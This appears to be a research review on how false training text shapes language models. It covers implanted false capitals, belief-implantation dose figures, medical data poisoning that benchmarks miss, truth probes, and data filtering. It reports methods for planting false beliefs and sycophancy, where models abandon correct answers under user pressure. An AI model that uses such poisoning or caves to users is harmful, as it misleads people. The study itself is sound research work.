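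In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made smaller changes. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers have released the training data and intermediate versions. With these, the researchers went back to an early point in pretraining, changed some of the documents that came next, and repeated that stretch of training. They did this with models of 1 and 7 billion parameters and tested simple facts, such as that the capital of France is Paris.

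Researchers tried to stop a model from learning certain facts by replacing every document in a stretch of its training text that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer, such as France and Paris. These made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer of that type. The learning disappeared completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer, which was up to 44% of the text.

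In the opposite experiment, they took documents that mentioned both out of the next stretch of training and used them earlier. The models then learned many, but not all, of the facts earlier. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either experiment.

Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that a model may also learn a fact from earlier text or from documents that indirectly connect the fact's subject and answer. All the facts they tested were true, but a false claim could have similar indirect support. If someone deleted every page that names Sydney as Australia's capital, pages about government meetings in Sydney might still make the claim seem likely. Counting only the documents that state a claim can therefore underestimate how much text supports it.

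Fine-tuning experiments give a rough idea of how many documents it takes to make a model believe a new false claim. Sutradhar and Roger trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts and measured a belief rate of 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. Slocum and colleagues found that belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, each about 500 tokens long. The studies used different models and tests, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

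Slocum and colleagues needed more documents to change the model's answers about less plausible claims, as one would expect if the documents had to overcome more of what the model had already learned. Variety among the documents also mattered more for these claims. Repeating a smaller set many times worked well for the plausible claims but less well for those that contradicted basic knowledge.

### False capitals beside true ones

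In *Misinformation without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) controlled how much true text accompanied a false claim. They continued training two small Qwen2.5 models on short statements about countries and their capitals. For each of 11 countries, the data contained 465 true statements and either 500 or 1,000 false ones, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". A direct test then gave the models the opening of a sentence and compared the probabilities they assigned to the true and false capitals as completions.

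With 500 false statements, 52% of the statements about each country's capital were false, and the models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of cases. With 1,000 false statements, the share rose to 68%, and the models preferred the false capital every time. Krestnikov's small models behaved similarly on unequal mixtures of true and false rules.

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B must have read many true statements about capitals during pretraining. Yet after further training with only 128 false statements per country, in a single run for each model, both preferred the false capitals in every direct test. A false statement in later, narrower training can therefore have much more influence than a true one in pretraining.

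The Qwen experiments also used a far larger share of false text than ordinary pretraining does. False statements made up about 21% of the training tokens at the lower dose and 35% at the higher one. The experiments show how a model responds when true and false statements compete, but they can't show how many web pages it would take to change a model's answer.

### Using the false capital in a game

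Tian and Rizoiu created a game called Guess the Capital to test whether a model that states a false capital also acts on it. The board has eight cities, including the country's true capital and the false one from training. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four named cities. It doesn't see the whole board, and its training contains no examples of the game.

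A fixed program then chooses the city whose seven correct answers best match the model's answers. Any two cities differ on four of the seven questions, so a single mistake never changes the choice. The program can choose the false capital over the true one only if the model's answers match the false capital on at least three of the four questions where the two differ, or on two with the help of a tie-break.

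The researchers trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country and compared them with copies trained on the same number of true statements. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct tests | False capital chosen in the game (true training → false training) | True capital chosen in the game (true training → false training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
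| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

All eight models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests, but they chose it in the game only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the models trained on true statements. The six models trained on four times as many false statements, 4,000 per country, still chose the false capital in at most 19.6% of games.

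Most of the gap appeared before the program combined the answers. The smallest Qwen model preferred the false capital in every direct test and in 94.5% of cases when it chose among eight cities. But on a single yes-or-no question that distinguished the two capitals, it favoured the false one only 42.4% of the time. Models trained on true statements did so 27% to 29% of the time.

Training on "The capital of France is Berlin" raises the probability of "Berlin" in similar sentences. It may have had much less effect on the answer to a question about whether the capital is in a list of four cities, because the context is different. Slocum and colleagues' models did use false facts in related tasks, perhaps because their training documents were more varied than those of Tian and Rizoiu, who used only five sentence templates.

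### What direct questions miss

A direct test can also underestimate the damage. Tian and Rizoiu found that game accuracy fell in all eight models, by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Gemma-2-9B had the largest drop, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often, so most of its additional mistakes were other cities. This can happen when some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one. Together, the answers may then best fit a third city that the training never presented as the capital.

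A model could switch to the false capital in the game even when it still preferred the true one in the direct test. At the 500-statement dose, each of the two small Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases on the direct test. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, those cases accounted for 12 of the 18 boards on which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one. In the smaller model, they accounted for 26 of 63.

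The test recorded only which capital had the higher probability, so it did not show how close the two probabilities had become. For the facts that the smaller model still got right, the true capital's average lead shrank from 18.4 to 0.15 (in natural logarithms per token).

Broader benchmarks can miss the problem too. Training on false capitals reduced Qwen3.5-9B's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, by 4.39 points, but training on true capitals reduced it by nearly as much, and the 0.31-point difference could easily be chance. Alber and colleagues' poisoned models performed about as well as unpoisoned ones on all five medical benchmarks. The researchers therefore developed a way to check a model's output against a database of medical relationships. NYU Langone, their institution, says this method detected 91.9% of malicious content in a simulation.

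Direct questions were least informative after Tian and Rizoiu tried to correct a model. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on data that replaced true capitals with false ones, then trained it further on true statements. The corrected model preferred the true capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons but won only 10.8% of games, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from random choices. Models given the same extra training but never trained on the false statements won 88.4%.

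The corrected models chose the false capitals on only 25 of 825 boards, so they hadn't kept a hidden belief in them. Before the correction, the models had won more than 80% of games, but afterward their answers to the yes-or-no questions were almost random. Correction did much less harm when the original training had included both true and false statements, lowering accuracy from 88.8% to 82.7%. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so it is unclear whether keeping the true statements reduced the harm.

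These results support testing a fact in several forms, including tasks that depend on it, and comparing the model with one trained on the same amount of true text. The wording of the task can also change the results substantially. Tian and Rizoiu asked three poisoned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B a total of 231 questions about the capitals of the affected countries, such as which currency the capital uses. The models answered for the false capital once when they gave only the answer, and 63 times when the prompt told them to name the capital first.

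## Can a model reason its way past the errors it was trained on?

Writing out an extra step led Tian and Rizoiu's poisoned models to use a false fact more often. A model can reason its way out of an error only if it has something more reliable to reason from, so it matters whether models represent the truth separately from the claims that appear most often in their training text.

### Larger models and common misconceptions

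The best-known evidence that language models repeat what is often said is *TruthfulQA*, for which Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions about misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They called a false answer an imitative falsehood if it was likely in the training text. They expected larger models to produce more of these falsehoods because larger models learn their training text more accurately.

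The largest models were generally the least truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The best combination of model and prompt answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The models answered at temperature zero, the setting at which they are most likely to repeat a popular myth.

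The scoring favoured small models somewhat, because "No comment" counted as truthful and small models gave less informative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where models couldn't decline to answer. Lin and colleagues had also dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, which lowered that model's score but doesn't explain the trend in other model families. Larger models did better on questions that had the same wording pattern but didn't involve a misconception.

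The trend held for models that had mostly learned to imitate text. Lin and colleagues suggested that training with other objectives would help more than increasing size, and in an appendix they reported better scores for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings, and WebGPT, which could search the web. All of them still scored far below humans, but their gains suggest that truthfulness depends on how a model is trained as well as on its size, so the 2021 result doesn't mean that larger models are always less truthful. TruthfulQA is also less useful now for testing new models, because its questions and answers have been public for years and may be in their training data.

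### Looking for the truth in a model's activations

A model that repeats a misconception may still represent the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find that answer without telling a probe which statements were true. They took yes-or-no questions, added "Yes" to one copy of each and "No" to another, and recorded the model's activations for both. They then trained a probe to turn each set of activations into a probability of being true, using the loss

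[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the two add up to 1.1 instead of 1, and the first term of the loss is the square of that 0.1 excess, or 0.01. The second term is the square of the smaller probability, or 0.04, and it keeps the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means true, so the researchers used whichever labelling scored better.

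On average, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model didn't fall, so the right answers were still in its activations when it gave wrong ones.

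Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss can't single out truth. A probe can reach a loss of zero by tracking any property that some questions have and others lack, such as containing an even number of letters or being a question most people would answer "yes" to. It only has to give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when a question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't.

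This happened in their experiments. They asked a model whether film reviews were positive, and included in each prompt the opinion of Alice, a character described as an expert everyone copies. Alice's opinion was random, but the probe learned to predict it instead of whether the review was positive.

### Truth, likelihood and popular belief

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They wanted to make sure the probes weren't just detecting likely text. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns France a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Across such negated statements, truth and likelihood had a correlation of −0.63. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind. Probes trained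 on true and false statements generalised well in larger models. For example, probes trained on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish words.

Marks and Tegmark also directly changed LLaMA-2-13B's activations for a false statement. When they moved them along the truth direction, the model treated the statement almost as if it were true. With their most successful probe, the shift closed 85% of the gap between the model's judgements of false and true statements.

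These results are good evidence that models represent more than the likelihood of the words, but much weaker evidence that they represent truth rather than popular belief. Statements like "Paris is in France", which nearly all text supports, are both true and commonly believed. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish the two using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes two probes, one trained to separate true statements from false ones and the other to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods they didn't. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, so the model seems to represent "people once believed this" separately from "this is true". However, modern text presumably rejects most of these old beliefs, so the truth was probably still the majority view in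 the training data. The researchers also warn that the truth probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of truth.

The false facts Slocum and colleagues implanted are closer to claims that most of the relevant text gets wrong. Ordinary truth probes mostly classified these implanted facts as true, which suggests that the truth direction depends on the training text, at least for claims that don't contradict basic knowledge.

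### How far a truth probe can be trusted

In recent tests, probes worked well on simple facts and less well on other tasks. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements about cities and tested them on harder tasks in the same subject, such as counting how many cities in a list are in Germany. They also tested arithmetic with up to three operations. The probes generalised much less well once the model had to work out intermediate results. This limitation is serious here because a probe for recalled facts is least reliable on errors that the model could only refute by working something out.

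A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer of the network it is trained on. In some early layers, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" got the negated versions almost exactly backwards. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, and Poulis and colleagues conclude that early layers may capture surface features of a sentence instead of its truth. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that superficial changes in wording made truth representations worse, even in models that usually answered correctly.

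Some researchers have concluded that models have no single representation of truth. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that the directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles, and uses this to explain why probes trained on one task fail on another. But in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that the ordinary angle between two probes poorly predicts whether they work on each other's data, while a measure that discounts directions in which the activations hardly vary predicts it almost perfectly. They also trained one probe that worked on every kind of statement they tried, so a shared direction can exist even when separate probes do not find it.

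The most striking failure involved sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The researchers had a model answer science and mathematics questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55 at detecting when the model had given in, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such probes did better on base models, which have not gone through the later stages of training. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, they scored 0.74 before those stages and 0.62 after.

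Ying and colleagues also pushed the model's activations along the general truth direction, which made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers. Pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth made it better. A probe can therefore find a general truth signal that the model doesn't use to choose its answers. A probe also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. In the small models studied in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), the more facts a model was unable to produce, the less of the truth signal a single direction captured.

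### Does false text damage the representation of truth?

A model would have less to reason from if training on one falsehood also made it worse at telling true from false on other subjects. A forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3 models on documents about one of three obviously false facts. A probe then estimated the probability that each of 40 unrelated, straightforward statements was true. The probe's averages for the 8-billion-parameter model are below.

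| Fine-tuning text | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| An invented dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics that depends on location | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Conversations with an assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

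The post concludes that false facts specifically make truth less linearly separable, or harder to divide from falsehood with a single plane. The last row weakens this conclusion because ordinary mathematics reduced the gap almost as much as the false facts did on average. Perhaps any sufficiently unfamiliar text has this effect. The gap is also an imperfect measure of separability, since a plane could still divide the statements perfectly when the averages are 0.70 and 0.03. In this model, the probe's scores fell for true statements but barely rose for false ones. The experiment used only 40 statements and two small models, so the result is more a reason to run a larger experiment than a reliable finding.

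### How reasoning could overturn a common error

Suppose a model has learned from its training text to give Sydney a 60% probability of being Australia's capital and Canberra 40%. Before answering, it might recall that the Australian parliament meets in Canberra. It could then infer that parliament would probably meet in Sydney if Sydney were the capital. Since parliament doesn't meet there, the model has a reason to lower Sydney's probability.

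How much doubt is justified depends on how reliable the connection is. If a parliament has a 95% chance of meeting in the capital and a 5% chance of meeting in the other city, Bayes' rule gives

0.4 × 0.95 / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 93%

for Canberra. This still isn't proof, because the Dutch parliament meets in The Hague although the capital is Amsterdam. The model could settle the question by looking up an official source. For an error in arithmetic, it could do the calculation another way or run a program.

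The argument works only if the related facts are more reliable than the error. If the pages that named Sydney as the capital also put the parliament there, recalling where parliament sits would make the model more confident in Sydney. Abreu and colleagues' models became much better at combining facts when they wrote out the intermediate step, but all the facts in that test were true.

Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents that presented false facts as true. Longer reasoning barely weakened the models' belief in those facts, even in Qwen3-32B, which was designed to reason at length. The researchers based the documents on a detailed description of a world in which each fact was true, including background, supporting arguments and consequences. A model that checks one of these claims against related knowledge may find other claims from the same invented world.

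Most popular myths probably have less support of this kind. People who repeat that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis rarely change other medical claims to fit, so a model's knowledge of joints may contradict the myth. Reasoning should therefore help more with isolated errors than with a consistent false story. Slocum and colleagues' models also gave up implanted facts most easily when those facts contradicted basic knowledge.

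Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a weaker test than asking it about related facts. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) identifies answers that a model gives more than 80% of the time but that don't fit its answers to related questions. These answers tend to concern obscure facts, which the researchers think the model has memorised without much understanding. An error that is common in the training text can be just as stable. If a model gives Sydney a 60% probability of being Australia's capital, it will name Sydney in most samples, and a majority vote over those samples would choose Sydney even more often.

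### Knowing when to check

A model that could find an error will do so only if it checks for one. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares how seven models responded to false statements that users raised directly or in passing. In the direct test, the user asked whether a statement was true. In the others, a student or professor asked for study resources or academic papers about the same statement.

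Most models objected to the false statement less often when the user asked for help than when the user asked for a check. They challenged it in 65.3% of their answers to requests for help. They also objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than when the user attributed it to a friend. Trusting a textbook more than a friend is usually sensible, but here every statement was wrong, and the models could often have recognised this if asked.

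The researchers then tried to make the models reconsider by starting each answer with "Wait a minute" and letting the model continue. The models objected more often, and in English some of them did so as often as when users asked directly. This suggests that, for these models, much of the problem was that they didn't check, and a prompt to check was enough to correct it. The method also sometimes made models object to true statements.

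Models also differed in how often they reconsidered on their own. More than 95% of the reasoning texts from two Qwen 3.5 models contained the word "wait", compared with 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Qwen models objected almost as often when asked for help as they did in the direct test. This fits the idea that reconsidering helps, although the models differ in many other ways.

Even when a model objects correctly, the reader may not take in the objection. In one experiment, 300 people rated the false statement before and after reading answers to the student's request. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutations reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, participants rated the statement inaccurate less than half the time. The answers to requests for help averaged nearly 47 lines, of which only two or three contained an objection.

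### Reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning can train a model to check its work. For example, a program can score each solution by comparing its final answer with the correct one. If recalculating a step often leads to the right answer, the model learns to do so more.

This removes the pressure to match frequencies. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With such a penalty, the best possible distribution is

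q(y) ∝ q₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where q₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, r(y) is its score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts with Canberra at 40% and Sydney at 60%, the program scores Canberra 1 and Sydney 0, and β is 0.25. Canberra's probability then rises to 97%, even though the pretraining text hasn't changed.

Under the same equation, if the person scoring the answers believes that Sydney is the capital, Sydney's probability rises to 99%. If the scorer can't tell the answers apart and gives them equal scores, Canberra stays at 40%. Burns and colleagues warned in 2022 that models trained for high human ratings may produce errors that the raters can't detect.

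Using other models as judges doesn't solve the problem. *JuryProbe* (2026) gives examples in which three model judges all accepted a false claim. In one, they accepted that the baseball player Alex Rodriguez was suspended for 169 games, but all three rejected the claim when given a reliable text with the correct figure of 211. The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how often judges make such errors, but they show that agreement among judges can't replace an outside source. As with Condorcet's jurors, judges that learned from similar text may share the same errors.

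Training of this kind therefore works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check an unlimited number of new answers. For historical or medical facts, someone has to compile an answer key first, and the training directly corrects only the errors that the key covers. The model might also learn a habit of checking that carries over to other questions, but that habit can't give it a fact it never learned. The model also has to produce the right answer sometimes before training can reward it. If it does so once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts will contain the right answer only 1.6% of the time.

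### When the prompt contradicts what the model knows

A model that searches the web or talks to a user also has to weigh new claims against its training. Mayne and colleagues' model mostly rejected false claims in its prompt when they came with warnings, with a belief rate of 15.3%. But persistent users can get models to abandon correct answers.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, selected factual questions that a model had answered correctly when asked in two wordings. A simulated user then argued for a false answer over four messages, beginning with a contradiction and ending with an appeal to authority. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer in 95.8% of cases. Among the Qwen 3.5 models, the rate fell with size, from 89.7% at 2 billion parameters to 55.4% at 9 billion.

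These rates depend heavily on what the user says. In a separate test of twelve other single-message challenges, the average rate of false answers was 13 to 29 percentage points lower than with the standard challenge, depending on the model.

The models could usually still produce the correct answer after giving in. A controlled comparison used 46 conversations in which Llama 3.2 3B had given in. With the whole conversation in its prompt, the model answered the question correctly 16 times. When the researchers replaced the earlier argument with a neutral exchange, it answered correctly 42 times. The same test showed no clear difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

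Adding evidence to follow-up claims helped, but less than one would hope. The researchers tested claims with and without evidence in 115 conversations where one of three models had adopted a false answer, and an automated grader counted the correct answers.

| Follow-up claim | Correct answers out of 115 |
|---|---|
| True, without evidence | 110 |
| True, with supporting evidence | 114 |
| False, without evidence | 7 |
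| False, with true evidence against it | 33 |

The models nearly always accepted true claims, even without evidence. When a false claim came with evidence against it, they still usually failed to give the correct answer. They seem to have followed the user's assertion more than the evidence. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which answered correctly in 12 of 18 such cases.

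Starting afresh solves only part of the problem. Dutta and colleagues tried a rule that, whenever a model changed its answer, asked it the question again without the conversation. This eliminated the few false answers that had persisted. But on a separate set of 200 cases where the user had correctly pointed out an error, the number of right answers fell from 163 to none, because the model no longer had the user's correction.

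The researchers ran the Qwen and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched off, and the models they ran locally had at most 9 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well a large reasoning model would weigh the same claims. The experiments also tested a user's arguments more than conflicting documents. Such documents may lack the social pressure of a conversation but offer other cues, such as a formal style, which already influences what models learn in training.

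### False claims in the news

Commercial chatbots combine all of these sources of error. In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on 10 false claims spreading online about topics in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026).

Ten claims are too few for a precise estimate, because each accounts for a tenth of the test. Replacing one claim that every chatbot rejects with one they all repeat would raise the overall rate by 10 percentage points. NewsGuard also chose claims that were already spreading, so the 28% doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong on ordinary questions.

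The figure also doesn't separate what the chatbots learned in training from what they found by searching. If a claim about recent news is too new to appear in a model's training data, a chatbot could still repeat it because a search returned a false page, the user's question assumed it was true, or the model guessed. Cleaner pretraining text would do little to stop a chatbot from repeating a false page published last week. Testing the same chatbots with search on and off, on both old and new claims, would show how much of the 28% comes from training.

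## What does removing false text gain, and what does it cost?

Developers discard most web text before training a model on the rest. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that the public dataset DCLM-Baseline keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. But hardly any of this filtering depends on whether a page is true, so its benefits don't show that removing falsehoods would help.

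People use words like "filtering" and "cleaning" for at least four different operations.

| Operation | What it does | Current use | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality filtering | Drops pages that are garbled, repetitive or unlike a set of good examples | Routine | Many, mostly on general benchmarks |
| Topic filtering | Drops pages about a chosen subject, such as dangerous biology | Some large developers report it | A few controlled experiments |
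| Falsehood filtering | Drops pages or claims that someone judges untrue | Apparently not routine | Fine-tuning experiments |
| Rewriting | Replaces errors with corrections and adds missing facts | Announced by Elon Musk for Grok | Apparently none on a whole corpus |

Outsiders can learn little from developers who say they remove harmful content. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that none of these developers had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how well it worked.

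### What quality filters select

A typical quality filter is a classifier that learns to tell a small set of good documents, such as Wikipedia articles, from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier of this kind gives a document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / [p_good(x) + p_web(x)]

Here p_good(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of x in the good set and in the web text. A document three times as likely in the good set as in the web text scores 0.75. The developer keeps only the highest-scoring documents. Accuracy affects the score only if it happens to correlate with the features of the good documents.

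Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text filtered, with varying strictness, by a classifier that separates a set of good documents from ordinary web pages. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But it often made them worse at predicting the good documents, because the classifier gives high scores to pages that are unlike the ordinary web as well as to pages that resemble the good set. The researchers conclude that the classifier's quality score is close to a measure of similarity in style or subject. A filter could therefore raise a science score by increasing the share of text that resembles the test questions, even if it removed no scientific errors.

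The benefit of filtering also shrinks as developers use more computation. Mohri and colleagues compared a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Models with 15 million parameters did worse on the full sample than on most of the filtered versions, however long they trained. But models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the full sample after several passes through it. The researchers project that training on a 240-trillion-token collection would become better than training on one standard filtered version of it at about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs, so developers still have good reason to filter.

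These comparisons mainly measured how well models predicted held-out text, and Mohri and colleagues don't claim that falsehoods do as little harm as junk. They expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if it sees enough passages that name Copenhagen. They defend unfiltered text because they think such passages are rare. To check this, they searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions and had a language model classify them. In astronomy, they found an average of 2.03 documents per question that supported the correct answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. In medical genetics, the figures were 2.80 and 0.23.

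This is useful evidence that most text is right about most exam questions. But the researchers chose subjects with rare keywords, and few people hold strong opinions about medical genetics. The ratio could be very different for questions about vaccines or diets.

### How junk takes up room for facts

Useless text can also reduce how many facts a model learns. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, training on text that was seven-eighths junk cut a model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20. Without junk, their models stored about one bit of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. For a model with a billion parameters, a 20-fold loss would reduce that from about a billion bits to 50 million. Each biography in the experiment holds about 48 bits, excluding the name, so the model would know about one million people instead of about 21 million.

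Longer training recovers most of the loss. When each useful fact appeared 300 times, capacity was three times lower than in the junk-free model that saw each fact 100 times. At 1,000 repetitions, it was only 1.3 times lower. This fits the result from Common Crawl, where unfiltered text also needed more training before it helped.

The junk did its damage because it was rare, and removing equally rare true facts would have freed just as much room, so the result isn't evidence that falsehoods in particular use up a model's memory. A popular myth is only one claim to store, however many pages repeat it. It does harm by competing with the right answer to the same question, and measurements of capacity don't capture that.

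### What happens when false answers are removed

Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, fine-tuned two 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on data with varying shares of false answers. The data came from FACO, a set of about 20,000 questions on science, common sense, reasoning and programming. Each question has a correct answer and a false one, with explanations written by ChatGPT. Cho tested the models on 16 benchmarks, including MMLU.

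| False answers in the training data | LLaMA 1, average | LLaMA 2, average | LLaMA 2, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.7% | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| 25% | 52.8% | 55.8% | 54.4% |
| 50% | 52.1% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| 75% | 50.1% | 51.1% | 49.3% |
| 100% | 48.0% | 45.7% | 19.7% |

Cleaning a dataset that was a quarter false would therefore have gained a modest one to two points on average. Cho picked the wrong option at random in the multiple-choice questions, so the errors were mostly random, and the models had already learned many of the answers in pretraining.

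Accuracy falls sharply when no true answers are left in the training data. LLaMA 2 then scored 19.7% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, so it must have recognised some right answers and avoided them. When asked which planet humans live on, it chose the Sun and gave a reason. A model trained only on false answers can learn one consistent rule, which is to answer wrongly, and apply it to new questions. Even one true answer in four was apparently enough to stop LLaMA 2 from learning that rule.

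*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests falsehood filtering more directly. The researchers had three models with about 7 billion parameters write about people, plots and medical terms. They split the texts into single claims, filtered these, and fine-tuned each model on what remained. One filter kept the claims that a reference document supported. Another used a probe to keep the claims that the model seemed to represent as true.

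In biographies by the fine-tuned Mistral 7B, 53.4% of claims were correct when the researchers had deleted claims from the training text at random, 69.5% when they had used the reference filter, and 76.6% when they had used the probe. The three methods ranked in the same order for every model and subject, although in one case the probe led by only a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers kept the amount of text equal across these conditions, so the gains came from which claims they removed.

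Fine-tuning Mistral on the reference documents gave only 54.9%, although these were the most accurate texts. A likely reason, based on earlier studies, is that training on correct but unfamiliar facts can encourage a model to state things it doesn't know. Removing statements the model doubts from the training text may instead teach it to state only what it knows.

This makes the probe good at filtering out invented details but probably bad at filtering out myths. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception may represent it as true, and the probe would then leave it in the text. Neither experiment involved removing falsehoods from pretraining text, where a model first learns its facts.

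### Why some unwanted text can help

Deleting unwanted text can also make a model harder to improve later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, up to 25% of the data. Then they tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 for the models' continuations of prompts.

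| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxic text. Steering also makes the model's ordinary writing worse, so the fairest comparison is between the 4chan model with weak steering and the clean model with strong steering. The 4chan model was still less toxic (16.3 against 19.8) and had a lower loss on ordinary text (2.65 against 2.88).

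Li and colleagues think that training on more toxic text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later training can suppress without changing much else. Probes detected toxicity slightly better in a model trained with 4chan posts. The benefit peaked when these posts made up about 10% of the training data and then declined, and the researchers warn that the best share will differ for other models.

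For factual errors, the toxicity result is a reason to keep some examples, alongside text that refutes them, but not to add more. A model that has read many myths might likewise recognise them more easily. But toxicity usually shows in the wording, so a model can learn to avoid insults without knowing any particular fact. A true sentence and a false one can differ by a single name. To avoid naming the wrong capital, a model has to know the right one, and extra copies of the false claim don't supply that knowledge.

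### What topic filtering removes

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning facts related to biological threats. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a technical list. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the pretraining text. For the last stage of pretraining, a milder filter passed the flagged documents to a classifier trained on expert-labelled examples. This cut the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.

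They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. On one test of the unwanted knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. The effect withstood fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, far more than earlier safeguards had survived.

This kind of filter removes stored knowledge, but the filtered models could still use the facts when a passage in the prompt supplied them. Similarly, a model that never saw a myth in training could answer correctly from an accurate search result, but it could also repeat the myth if a search result contained it.

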